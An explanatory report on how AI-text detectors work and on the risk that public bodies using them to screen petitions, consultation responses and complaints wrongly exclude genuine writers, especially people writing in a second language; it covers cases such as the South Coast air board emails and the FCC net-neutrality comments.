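# Screening petitions, public comments and complaints with AI-text detectors: who is wrongly shut out

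## Civic submissions and how AI-text detectors judge them

An AI-text detector is software that estimates how likely it is that a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, wrote a text. Editors already use detectors to screen out manuscripts, and Johnston's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) reports on writers who say they were falsely accused as a result. As more people use AI to write to government, some public bodies are considering running the same software on civic submissions, meaning the comments, petitions and complaints they receive from the public.

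Suppose a tenant writes 150 words to her council about damp in her flat. She writes every word herself, but she has complained before and borrows the tone of the council's own letters: "I am writing to raise a formal complaint", "I look forward to hearing from you soon". The council's AI-text detector scores her message 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the council flags anything above 0.7. Her complaint goes into a folder for suspected AI text, which an officer empties once a month without replying. How much harm that does depends partly on the kind of submission she sent.

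### What people send, and why

Before a US federal agency makes a rule, it usually publishes a draft and takes written comments from anyone. Planning authorities do much the same with building projects. These comments supply arguments. Marcum and Paine (2026), former federal officials who had to read and answer comments, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs the process, does not require agencies to consider how many arrive. The arguments sometimes change the rules. *DOCKET* (2026), a dataset that links 42.3 million comments to the rules they addressed, shows that agencies adopt commenters' wording in 11–26% of the provisions they rewrite. An agency is barely affected by losing one copy of a comment that 5,000 people sent, but if it loses the only comment from someone who knows how a valve fails, it loses the argument too.

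Petitions show how many people support a cause. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, studied Change.org, where signatures help a cause win media attention and persuade decision-makers. On the UK Parliament's site, the government must respond to a petition with 10,000 signatures, and Parliament considers a debate at 100,000. One person writes the petition and everyone else only signs it, so an office that rejected a petition because of its AI-detector score would also discard the signatures of thousands of people who didn't write it.

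A complaint seeks a remedy for the person who sends it. If screening removes a tenant's complaint about damp, nobody else is going to report the problem.

Officials are not supposed to count rulemaking comments like votes, but a large number can still influence them. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* describes a Southern California air-quality board that voted 7–5 against phasing out gas appliances after receiving some 20,000 emails, many of them suspect. UK government consultations publish the percentages for and against.

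### Three ways to score a text

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, sort detectors into three families.

The oldest family measures how predictable the wording is. A language model assigns a probability to each next word, and perplexity sums up how poorly it predicted the whole text. If the model gave the words probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

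In the tenant's letter, "I look forward to" is followed by "hearing from you soon". If a model gives those last four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.25, the product is 0.08 and the perplexity is about 1.9. If she had written that the damp "has reached Nan's piano", the model might give those four words probabilities of 0.1, 0.02, 0.005 and 0.1, for a product of one in a million and a perplexity of about 32. (These probabilities are made up, and real models work on pieces of words.) Language models tend to produce likely words, so a detector of this family flags low perplexity. But polite formulas are predictable whoever types them, so it can wrongly flag a person's writing.

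A second family compares probabilities to correct for that. Binoculars, a well-known example, divides how badly a model predicts the actual words by how badly it predicts the words that a closely related model would have chosen in the same places. In the tests in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), the pair was Falcon-7B and its instruction-trained version. An objection to a housing scheme that turns on a rare liverwort will contain odd words whether a botanist or a chatbot wrote it, and the division allows for that. Say the second number is 3.0 for this subject. The botanist's own text comes in at 3.3, a ratio of 1.1; a chatbot's version at 2.4, a ratio of 0.8. Binoculars normally flags anything below 0.85, so only the chatbot's version gets a flag. (Its scale runs backwards compared with most others, where a high score means AI.)

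The third family of detectors consists of classifiers. A developer collects texts of known origin, labels each one human or AI, and trains a neural network to tell them apart. A classifier for complaints could be trained on 1,000 old letters and 1,000 chatbot letters about the same grievances. The network might pick up on paragraphs of similar length, frequent use of "furthermore", or a pattern no one can name. Pangram and GPTZero, two of the main commercial products, are classifiers, and Pangram's developers train it on human samples paired with closely matching machine-written ones. The score doesn't show why a text was judged human or AI, which makes it hard for an office to explain its decision to a complainant.

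### The threshold and its two errors

Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector flags a text. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that get a false flag, and the detection rate is the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags. Moving the threshold changes both rates.

In a hypothetical example, a detector scores ten human letters and ten AI letters on the same scale. The human letters score 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.44, 0.58, 0.71 and 0.86. The AI letters score 0.35, 0.52, 0.66, 0.74, 0.81, 0.88, 0.93, 0.96, 0.98 and 0.99. The tenant's letter is the human letter that scores 0.71.

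| Threshold | False positive rate | Detection rate | The tenant's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | 90% | flagged |
| 0.7 | 20% | 70% | flagged |
| 0.9 | 0% | 40% | passes |

The better commercial detectors separate AI text from human text far more accurately than this, but they still trade missed AI text against false flags. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and found that Originality.ai caught more AI text than its rivals but also wrongly flagged more human text. The trade-off also depends on which results count as a flag. GPTZero labels texts "AI", "mixed" or "human" and attaches a confidence level. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested it on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. False flags were rare when only the "AI" label counted, but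 the false positive rate rose about tenfold when the study also counted "mixed" and accepted lower confidence. An office that wants to catch people who merely polished a letter with AI is likely to use those settings.

Detectors can give very different results on the same human texts. Park and colleagues ran 13 freely available detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT. The four word-predictability detectors flagged 99.8% to 100% of them. The probability-comparison tools flagged between 0.0% (Binoculars) and 25.2% (Fast-DetectGPT), and the three classifiers flagged between 16.7% and 93.1%. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. The team used every tool on its factory settings, so some of the worst figures may mostly reflect badly placed thresholds, but an office that downloads a free detector gets the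 same settings.

The gap between a commercial and an open detector is just as wide on ordinary web pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested detectors on 20,100 pages from before the arrival of language models. The commercial detector Pangram 4 wrongly flagged 2 of them, while an open model wrongly flagged 1,593, or about 8%. On a test set of non-English AI text, Pangram 4 missed 29% and the open model missed 64%.

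A low false positive rate alone is weak evidence that a detector works, since a detector that never flagged anything would have a rate of 0%. The manuscripts of Park and colleagues were all written by humans, so they can't be used to measure what AI-written text Binoculars would miss.

The base rate is the share of all submissions that are AI-written. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are AI-written, and it depends on both the detector and the base rate. It falls as the base rate falls, because a larger share of the flagged texts are then human-written. Vendors' headline accuracy figures don't show precision.

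### What an office can do with a flag

Screening means using the score to decide what happens to a submission. The options run from mild to severe:

- Label it. The office files or publishes the submission as usual, with a note attached. A 2024 bill text from the House Oversight Committee (2024) would have federal agencies label mass comments and adopt a policy on computer-generated ones.
- Send it to a person, who reads it before anything else happens.
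- Ask the sender to verify that they sent it, or that they wrote it. These are different questions, and a person who used a chatbot can truthfully answer yes to the first.
- Count it for less, by moving it down the queue, lumping it in with a campaign or leaving it out of the published percentages.
- Discard it. In California, Senate Bill 1159, which Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced in February 2026, would let public agencies ignore feedback that AI generated.

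People are silenced when an office discards their submission or gives it less weight, or when they never send it for fear of a false flag. Milder uses of a detector, such as alerting staff, can also silence people. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay from ChatGPT's first months, considered an alert that would prompt staff to read a comment with some scepticism, and doubted that this would be reasoned or fair. It also pointed out that the Administrative Procedure Act requires only that the commenter be a "person", and a person can submit a comment no matter who or what drafted it. On that reading, even a correct flag gives a federal agency no obvious ground for discarding a comment.

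Verification can also exclude real commenters, because most people don't answer. After the gas-appliance vote, the South Coast Air Quality Management District contacted roughly 175 of the people whose names were on the emails. Five replied, and three of those said they had sent nothing, which is good reason to suspect the campaign. But rejecting comments from everyone who didn't reply would have excluded about 170 people, some of whom may well have been real and too busy to answer.

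The third kind of silencing is the hardest to count because the office has no record of it. Dylan Plummer, a Sierra Club campaign adviser, told Planning Magazine that he expects new guardrails to discourage people from taking part.

### What public bodies have actually done

Some agencies were considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written, according to a Bloomberg report that Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) excerpted in June. The clearest case of officials examining text for signs of AI is again South Coast, where an internal review looked at language patterns and metadata. The agency called the emails suspect but never firmly concluded that AI had written them. Planning Magazine does not identify any software used in the review.

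Elsewhere, responses have mostly not involved checking whether AI wrote a submission. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the US Transportation Department use AI to sort comments by stance or topic, according to another Bloomberg report in SEJ, *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Ceredigion council in Wales accepts that residents may use AI for complaints and advises them to check the result for false claims and for laws that don't apply in Wales (Wallace, *Ceredigion council issues warning over AI-generated complaints*, 2026). Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, who hears appeals over requests for environmental information, stopped accepting appeals by email. Officials wanted fewer long AI-written appeals, according to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026),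 but one of them remarked that people could paste the same text into the web form.

No confirmed case has turned up of a public body discarding submissions because of an AI-text detector's score. The nearest case is a mass discard on other grounds. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that the health department received 118,756 responses to a 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping and discarded 90,835 as the work of bots. The department relied on answers that didn't fit the path a person takes through the form, many duplicates, and bursts from a small number of IP addresses. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), which summarises a journal article by Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, notes that the discarded responses consisted only of multiple-choice answers, so there was no text to assess. With them included,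 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose restrictions on disposable vapes, whereas 79.6% of the remaining respondents were in favour.

The department's evidence sounds strong, and the discard was probably right. But Maani and Gilmore could not check the evidence because the department refused to release the metadata and has not disclosed its exact methods. An office could likewise be using a detector without disclosing it, so the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no office does.

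Nearly all the evidence on false flags comes from other kinds of writing, such as academic manuscripts, student essays and web pages. Civic submissions are often much shorter. The median manuscript in Park and colleagues' collection had 950 words, while the median Change.org petition had 110 before the site added its AI writing tool. Corpus and colleagues had 1.5 million petitions but declined to rely on a general detector because such tools may be biased. They built a classifier for Change.org's own tool instead. A council could get a better estimate of the false-flag rate for its own complaints by running the detector on those it received before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and counting the flags.

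## Which problem the screen is meant to solve

A council that starts looking for an AI-text detector has probably just had a consultation go wrong. Perhaps too many replies came in, or hundreds of them sounded oddly alike, or a resident rang to ask why the council was answering a letter she had never sent. Staff may call all of it "AI comments", but there are at least four separate problems here:

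- Borrowed names. Someone sends comments in the names of real people who never agreed to it.
- One sender posing as many. A person or firm submits under a crowd of invented names.
- Volume and length. More text arrives than staff can read, even if every sender is real and honest.
- Machine drafting. A real person has a language model write up his own objection.

A detector analyzes only the wording, so it can provide some evidence of machine drafting, but it can help with the other three problems only when the sender happened to use a language model.

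### The South Coast emails

The South Coast Air Quality Management District, the agency behind the gas-appliance vote, regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 it proposed two rules on home heating. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, manufacturers would have paid a fee on each gas furnace or water heater they sold, and heat pumps were supposed to reach 90% of heater sales by 2036. People could still have bought gas heaters. The agency expected the rules to prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

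The board's agenda items normally attract fewer than ten comments, but this one attracted more than 20,000 emails in opposition. On 6 June the board rejected the rules 7–5. A Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted as Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, later traced the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that sells what it calls an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. In a sponsored interview, Campaigns & Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, Klink said he had needed "real emails from real voters". CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the firm had approached more than half a million people and sent personalised messages, whereas most platforms send form letters. When the agency amended the rules partway through, CiviClick started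 again and produced three times as many emails as in the first round.

Agency staff noticed that one email in the batch thanked the executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own staff had drafted. They also noticed that several messages that appeared to come from different people had come from the same CiviClick address. The agency's cybersecurity team then asked 172 of the people whose names were on the emails whether they had sent them or allowed someone else to. Of the five who replied, two had sent their letters and three knew nothing about them. A Sierra Club campaigner, whose organisation supported the rules, separately reached four people on the list, and all four said they hadn't written, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), which carries a Fast Company article.

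CiviClick denies sending any email without consent. Clevinger also denies that the firm used AI in this campaign, although he confirmed to Takemura that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club told her he was "highly skeptical".

Three disowned letters out of five is a tiny sample. Even if the five people had been drawn at random from the whole batch, the result would be consistent with a true share of disowned letters anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They weren't, and a woman who finds her name on a letter she never wrote has more reason to reply than someone who did write, although she might also mistake the agency's message for spam. Some people also forget a form they once clicked through. The agency said it could not draw a definitive conclusion. It seems likely to me that the campaign used some names without permission, but nobody outside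 CiviClick can say whether it was a handful or most of them. California lawmakers have asked the state's Attorney General to find out, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

Running all 20,000 emails through a good detector would not have shown the agency who had agreed to write. If Clevinger is right and CiviClick used no AI, nearly every email would have passed, including the three disowned letters. If Plummer is right, the same software probably wrote all five letters, so the detector would have flagged the two genuine ones too. The useful clues were the shared sending address, the misdirected thank-you and the answers from the people themselves.

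It's also unclear how much the emails changed the vote. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly had an influence, and Klink and Clevinger, who were promoting their own work, gave them much of the credit. But Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reported at the time that board members worried about the electric grid and about costs to property owners and manufacturers. A federal prosecutor had also warned the board to expect a legal challenge, and by Klink's count almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. The vote was close, so the emails may still have tipped it.

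Similar complaints have come from other places. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, part of another CiviClick campaign, and learned that the constituents had never sent them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people disowned emails opposing air-quality rules. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that a software company sent at least 85 letters there on behalf of the Bay Area Council, a business group. She found from lobbying disclosures that the oil company Chevron had given the Council about $150,000 in the same quarter as the Council's campaign, but a detector can't show who paid for a letter. New Mexico's environment department changed its comment portal in August after reports of fraudulent submissions supporting a data centre's air permits, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment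 department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026).

### Eighteen million fakes without a chatbot

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality, the rules that barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, 2021).

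About 8.5 million of the fakes came from a campaign that broadband companies funded. The companies paid lead generators, marketing firms that collect people's details, more than $4 million, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). That is about 50 cents a comment. Attorney General Letitia James said such firms lured people to their websites "with freebies", took their identities and made up the responses, WBFO (2021) reported. Her office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud.

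Supporters of net neutrality benefited from fakes too. A single college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million comments, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. The docket therefore had both lead generators using other people's names and one sender posing as many people, each on a huge scale. Before the repeal, Fortune (2017) covered an analysis that found more than a million comments were probably fake, and noted that some used stolen personal information.

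A perfect AI-text detector would have flagged none of the 18 million, because modern language models did not exist yet. An office that relied on one would have had some reason to feel reassured, and that false reassurance might have been worse than having no detector.

Simple text matching can find the copies when a campaign sends the same paragraph 100,000 times. A language model can write 100,000 different paragraphs that make the same point, which leaves no copies to find. This is the best argument for using a detector against borrowed names, because it might replace a clue that offices are losing. But a forger who knows about the detector can go back to human-written templates or pay a few people to write variations, and the detector then has no AI text to flag.

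### Flooding by real people

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) is the best survey of how AI is changing the load on public offices. It defines "agentic flooding" as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI tools and strains a service. Despite the name, the term includes people who simply ask a chatbot to write a letter.

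They searched 12 countries and the same 13 areas of government in each, from benefits to public consultations. A language model with web search proposed 2,288 services that AI might be flooding. To get into the dataset, a case had to pass three tests:

- There had to be a plausible way for AI to make that particular request cheaper, such as drafting a complaint that people can submit online.
- An official statement or another good source had to show that demand had changed in a matching way. A rising graph was not enough.
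- The government body itself, or a reputable outside source, had to attribute the change to AI.

Only 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions passed, fewer than one in twenty. A human reviewer checked all 84. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources did in the other 26.

In 87% of the cases, a language model wrote something legally sophisticated and a person did the rest of the process by hand. Schmitz and colleagues classed 90% of the cases as involving more complex requests, which includes longer ones, and 60% as involving more requests, with half involving both. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. Most cases involved ordinary users acting in good faith. Some people cheated, for example by sending AI-generated medical certificates to get disability benefits in Brazil, and a few cases involved organised campaigns.

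The researchers warn that their data can't show that AI caused any surge, or how common such surges are. Some of the rises began before ChatGPT came out, and only 25 cases had figures over time. The search also collected only positive cases, so it can't show how many services saw no change. The 87% needs particular care because cases that involve text are more likely to be noticed and so to get into the dataset. Officials can recognise chatbot prose in a long letter, but a form filled in with an AI tool looks like any other form.

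Still, the study makes it hard to assume that an AI-written submission is dishonest. If most of the people behind a surge are real tenants, patients and taxpayers, even a perfectly accurate detector will mostly flag their submissions. Some governments have responded without judging the text, such as by considering fees or, in Japan, blocking submissions from certain IP addresses.

One person can also send a large number of objections. longwall's newsletter on English planning, *How AI is slowing down the planning system*, describes a housing application in the Midlands that drew more than 500 objection emails from one resident, all apparently written with AI. They included an error-filled 160-page "report" attacking the developer's 35-page transport statement. A detector might well have flagged those emails, but the council could also find them by sorting its inbox by sender.

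### What a detector would catch

| Problem | Would a detector catch it? | Whom would it catch by mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed names | Only if a language model wrote the text. It can't see whether the named person agreed. | People who willingly joined the same campaign and let its software draft their message |
| One sender posing as many | Only if a language model wrote the text. It scores each text separately, so it doesn't link them. | Unconnected people who each asked a chatbot for help |
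| Volume and length | It doesn't measure either. It may flag the AI-written part of a flood. | Honest people whose cases are complicated and who needed help to set them out |
| Machine drafting | Often, though it misses some, and light edits are harder to catch. | People who wrote every word themselves in a predictable style |

The last column covers two kinds of mistake. Only the entry for machine drafting describes false flags. In the other three rows, the detector may be right about the wording while the office is wrong about what the flag means, though human writers can be falsely flagged there too. A more accurate detector reduces false flags, but it doesn't help a man who used a chatbot and lives next to the proposed bypass.

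If a firm sends 400 comments under 400 invented names, all drafted by a chatbot, the detector gives all of them high scores. It would give the same scores to comments from 400 neighbours who had each independently asked a chatbot for help. To tell the two apart, the office has to compare the submissions with each other and check when they arrived, what address they came from and whether the names match real residents. The UK health department relied on this kind of evidence when it discarded responses it suspected came from bots.

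Of the problems a screen might address, detectors are built to find only machine drafting, which is the least clearly a problem. California now partly separates it from the others in Senate Bill 1159, the bill on AI-generated feedback mentioned earlier, which became law on 30 September 2026. In the final text (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026), AI systems do not count as members of the public under the state's transparency and rulemaking laws. The law bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted an agency, but people may still use AI for their own dealings with government if they submit at about the volume and frequency an ordinary person would. Agencies may use a "disclosure verification tool" to find out whether AI is present.

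The law therefore lets an agency check for AI but protects most of the people the check would find. Its ban on impersonation applies only to people who use AI, so a campaign that pasted the same human-written paragraph under names taken from an old mailing list would not break that section, though it might well break other laws.

### The case for screening

AI-written objections take up staff time. According to longwall, planning officers have to read and record them on the same basis as any others, even when they are wrong or irrelevant to planning. At two minutes a page, that 160-page report would take more than five hours to read. Long generated objections also make it harder to find out what residents are worried about. One objector accidentally sent the council his whole conversation with ChatGPT. After it drafted a letter setting out his concerns, he asked whether there was anything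 else to add, and it suggested flood risk, heritage and community identity, none of which he seemed to have worried about before.

A detector saves time only if staff then read flagged submissions less carefully or skip them. If an office must consider every comment, flagging adds a step. The strain on staff so far looks manageable in most places. Schmitz and colleagues found overworked staff and calls for bigger budgets, but they judged the impact moderate, and modest compared with earlier mass comment campaigns.

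Doing nothing about fake comments also harms real commenters. About 250 people joined the South Coast meeting, in person or online, to speak for or against the rules, while the board had received 20,000 emails of doubtful origin. If officials respond by distrusting all emails, they will also disregard the sincere ones. In Ohio, where regulators have received comments in the names of people who never authorised them or don't exist, SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes the fakes as diluting the impact of people who took the time to write. Critics of screening have to weigh the harm of silencing someone by discarding a real letter against the risk that thousands of forged letters can weaken everyone else's.

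In theory, a detector could help most with distorted counts. Suppose a council's consultation gets 1,000 replies, 400 in favour of a plan and 600 against, but one firm forged 300 of the replies against it, using a language model and borrowed names. Without screening, the council would report 60% against, although 57% of the real respondents are in favour. Suppose also that 20 of the real supporters and 60 of the real opponents drafted their replies with AI. The council discards every reply flagged by a detector that catches 90% of AI-written text and never flags human-written text. This removes 270 forgeries and 72 real people's replies, and the published result becomes 58% in favour, close to the true 57%.

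The count improves a great deal, but it excludes 72 people who did nothing wrong. The improvement also depends on the firm having used AI. If its own staff had written the paragraphs, the council would have discarded the same 72 replies, kept all 300 forgeries and published a result of 59% against.

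## False flags on people writing in a second language

Unlike the council's detector in the last example, real detectors sometimes flag human writing. The best-known evidence on whose writing they flag dates from 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out.

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on two sets of human-written essays. One set held 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, the English test that many foreign university applicants take. The other held 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 14. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the eighth-graders' essays. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays (19.8%), and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91.

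Taylor Hahn, who taught at Johns Hopkins University, told The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* that over a semester he saw the AI detector in Turnitin, a plagiarism checker, flag international students far more often than others. It labelled more than 90% of one student's paper as AI-generated, but the student immediately showed him drafts and highlighted PDFs, and Hahn decided the tool was wrong. That's one teacher's impression. His student could show him the evidence over Zoom, but a man who writes to his council about missed bin collections probably has no drafts, and the council won't call him to ask.

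### Why a small vocabulary looks like a machine

Liang and colleagues blamed perplexity. People usually know fewer words in a second language, so they reach for common ones, and common words are easier for a language model to predict. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays. The team also checked 1,574 papers accepted at ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference whose deadlines fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, even after the team allowed for how highly reviewers had rated the papers. (Country is a rough stand-in for first language, and the result only just passed the usual test of significance.)

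To test the explanation, the team asked ChatGPT to reword the essays. When they asked it to make the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the average share flagged fell from 61% to 12%. When they asked it to use simpler words in the eighth-graders' essays, as a non-native speaker might, the average share flagged rose from 5% to 57%.

This is good evidence that word choice drove the scores. But ChatGPT did the rewriting for both sets of essays, so a flag on a simplified eighth-grade essay is not clearly a false flag. The TOEFL half is stronger evidence of false flags, because the detectors flagged the untouched human essays five times as often as the versions ChatGPT had rewritten.

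The comparison between the two groups is weaker because the TOEFL writers and the eighth-graders differed in age, schooling and the task they were given, as well as in first language, and any of these could affect a score. Liang and colleagues called the work a pilot study with small samples, and most of the detectors they tested relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

Detectors that don't calculate perplexity can also have this problem. Turnitin's chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, told The Markup that the company's tool shouldn't share the bias because it had been trained on writing by multilingual students. But she admitted that the tool learns from its training essays to associate complex writing with human authors.

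### Mistakes push the score the other way

People writing in a second language also make mistakes, and a language model finds mistakes very hard to predict. Suppose three residents each start a complaint with "The damp in my flat", and a model gives their next four words these invented probabilities:

| Writer | Next four words | Probabilities | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent writer | has blistered the skirting | 0.2, 0.005, 0.4, 0.02 | 19 |
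| Learner with a small vocabulary | is a big problem | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 | 4 |
| Learner who also makes two mistakes | are a big probleme | 0.01, 0.1, 0.1, 0.0005 | 67 |

A detector that flags low perplexity would flag a learner who writes correct, plain English. Mistakes raise perplexity, so a learner who makes them would be less likely to be flagged than a fluent writer. Whether learners as a group score low or high on perplexity therefore depends on which effect is stronger, and that can differ between languages.

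Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, compared 450 Czech essays by foreign learners with 450 essays by native Czech schoolchildren, matched by length. The learners had studied Czech for at least two years, and the largest groups were speakers of Russian and Chinese. The study measured entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity and so ranks texts in the same order. The learners' essays averaged 3.48 and the children's 3.19, or perplexities of roughly 32 and 24. The learners' essays were therefore harder to predict, and with samples of this size the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

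In a word-by-word analysis, spelling and grammar errors seemed to be the main reason. Language models process a long word in pieces. The first piece may be hard to predict, but the later ones are easy unless the word is misspelled. Czech changes word endings far more than English does, so learners have more chances to make mistakes.

Their way of measuring doesn't explain the difference, because when they applied it to Liang's English essays, the TOEFL essays averaged 2.5 and the eighth-graders' 2.99, a gap in the same direction as in 2023.

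Entropy also fell as learners improved. A small set of 29 essays by proficient foreign speakers averaged 2.97, compared with 3.48 for the main group. If perplexity alone determined who was flagged, the people most at risk would be those who no longer make mistakes but have not yet built up a wide vocabulary. Many of the people who feel able to write to a public office in their second language may fit that description.

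### Three Czech detectors

Al Ali and colleagues then tested three kinds of detector on the Czech essays: a classifier that only counted words, a neural network classifier, and Plagramme, a commercial product. They trained the first two themselves on Czech news, magazines and books, paired with text from GPT-4o.

The word-counting classifier wrongly flagged 8.7% of the learners' essays and 6.2% of the native children's, a gap that could easily be chance. The neural network at first looked biased against learners, wrongly flagging 47.6% of their essays and 28.4% of the native children's. But the native children's files contained an unusual character, the non-breaking space, and the network somehow treated rare characters as a sign of human writing. When the researchers replaced the non-breaking spaces with ordinary ones, the native children's rate rose to about 58%, above the learners' rate.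 After they retrained the network with random characters mixed into its texts, the rates were 32.6% for learners and 37.7% for native children. Plagramme wrongly flagged 2% of learners' essays and 1% of native children's, in samples of 100 essays or fewer per group.

None of the three detectors was consistently harder on learners, but two of them were still poor detectors. The retrained network flagged 76% of the essays by proficient foreign speakers and 66% of those by native speakers aged 16 to 18. These rates are roughly equal, but they would make the detector useless to an office. The word-counter and the network also flagged a large share of thesis abstracts. The evidence on proficient speakers is thin as well. Plagramme flagged none of their 29 essays, but a detector that wrongly flags 10% of such essays would still flag none of the 29 about one time in twenty. Most of the 29 writers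 were native speakers of other Slavic languages, for whom Czech is a relatively easy second language.

The researchers found only weak links between a text's entropy and any detector's scores. Perplexity may explain the 2023 results but have little to do with how newer products work.

Their side experiment on English is more worrying. Plagramme flagged 23.1% of Liang's TOEFL essays (21 of 91) and none of the eighth-graders'. That is much better than the 48% flagged by the best detector in 2023, but the same product had shown almost no bias in Czech. Within the English essays, lower entropy did not go with higher detector scores, so something else was triggering the flags, and the researchers don't know what.

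Part of the gap between groups may come from the conditions in which each group usually writes. A TOEFL writer answers a set question against the clock and has often practised a standard structure, with an opening that restates the question and a paragraph for each reason. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detectors in Russian, argues that more rule-bound writing may score as more machine-like. Even if this explains part of the gap, a man whose complaint follows a template he learned in an English class would still be flagged. But the size of the gap may not be the same for letters as for exam essays.

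### The same manuscript before and after editing

Any comparison of two groups of people is open to doubts of this kind. Park and colleagues, whose false positive rates on manuscripts by non-native writers appeared earlier, avoided some of them by comparing two versions of 135,389 manuscripts, the author's own and one that a native speaker at an editing company had corrected. The author, topic and argument stay the same, so any change in the score must come from the wording. In the typical manuscript, the editor's additions and deletions came to about 17.5% of the original length.

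The false positive rates, which ran from 0.0% to 100.0% across the 13 detectors, moved in opposite directions after the same editing:

| Detector | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|
| MAGE (classifier) | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| RADAR (classifier) | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (compares probabilities) | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ (compares probabilities) | 19.9% | 27.3% |

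The texts date from before 2023, so they were not written with ChatGPT. With MAGE, the writers' second-language wording seems to have counted against them, and the more an editor changed, the further the AI score fell. With Fast-DetectGPT, the original wording gave some protection, and polishing removed it. Asking a fluent friend to correct her letter could therefore help or hurt a resident, depending on which detector the council bought, and she has no way of finding out. For six of the 13 detectors, the shift was too small to matter much in practice.

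The study can't measure bias against non-native writers because it has no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison. That matters a lot for the highest rates. The team converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged everything above 0.5. For one of the word-predictability detectors, this meant flagging any text more predictable than a perplexity of about 148. The sentence about damp reaching "Nan's piano", invented earlier as an example of surprising writing, scored about 32, so this detector would have flagged nearly every native speaker too.

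*Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) reprints error rates from RAID, a large benchmark of texts from many sources. At the same cutoff of 0.5, GLTR, a word-predictability detector, flagged nearly all the human texts in both sets: 99.3% in the benchmark and 99.9% of the company's manuscripts before editing. RADAR flagged 3.5% of the human texts in the benchmark but 88.3% of the manuscripts. Second-language English could explain that jump, but so could academic style or a difference in how the two teams ran the tool.

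The 0.0% at the other end is for Binoculars and needs checking before anyone relies on it. The paper's printed formula gives a high AI score to text with a high Binoculars ratio, but a low ratio is normally the sign of AI. The formula would flag the botanist's own objection from the earlier example, which has a ratio of 1.1, and pass the chatbot's version, which has a ratio of 0.8. This may only be a misprint, but if the paper calculated its results this way, the 0.0% is meaningless.

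The researchers rely on the editing company's policy for their claim that the editors rewrote by hand, and one of them works there, but this does little to weaken the pre-2023 results. It matters more to a public office that the team tested no commercial detectors and that most of the texts were academic papers and application essays.

### Learners and native speakers on the same task

When both groups take the same test, differences in language are less easily confused with differences in task. In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) ran four freely available detectors on persuasive essays from American school writing assessments, about 4,000 by pupils whose schools class them as English learners and 4,000 by other pupils.

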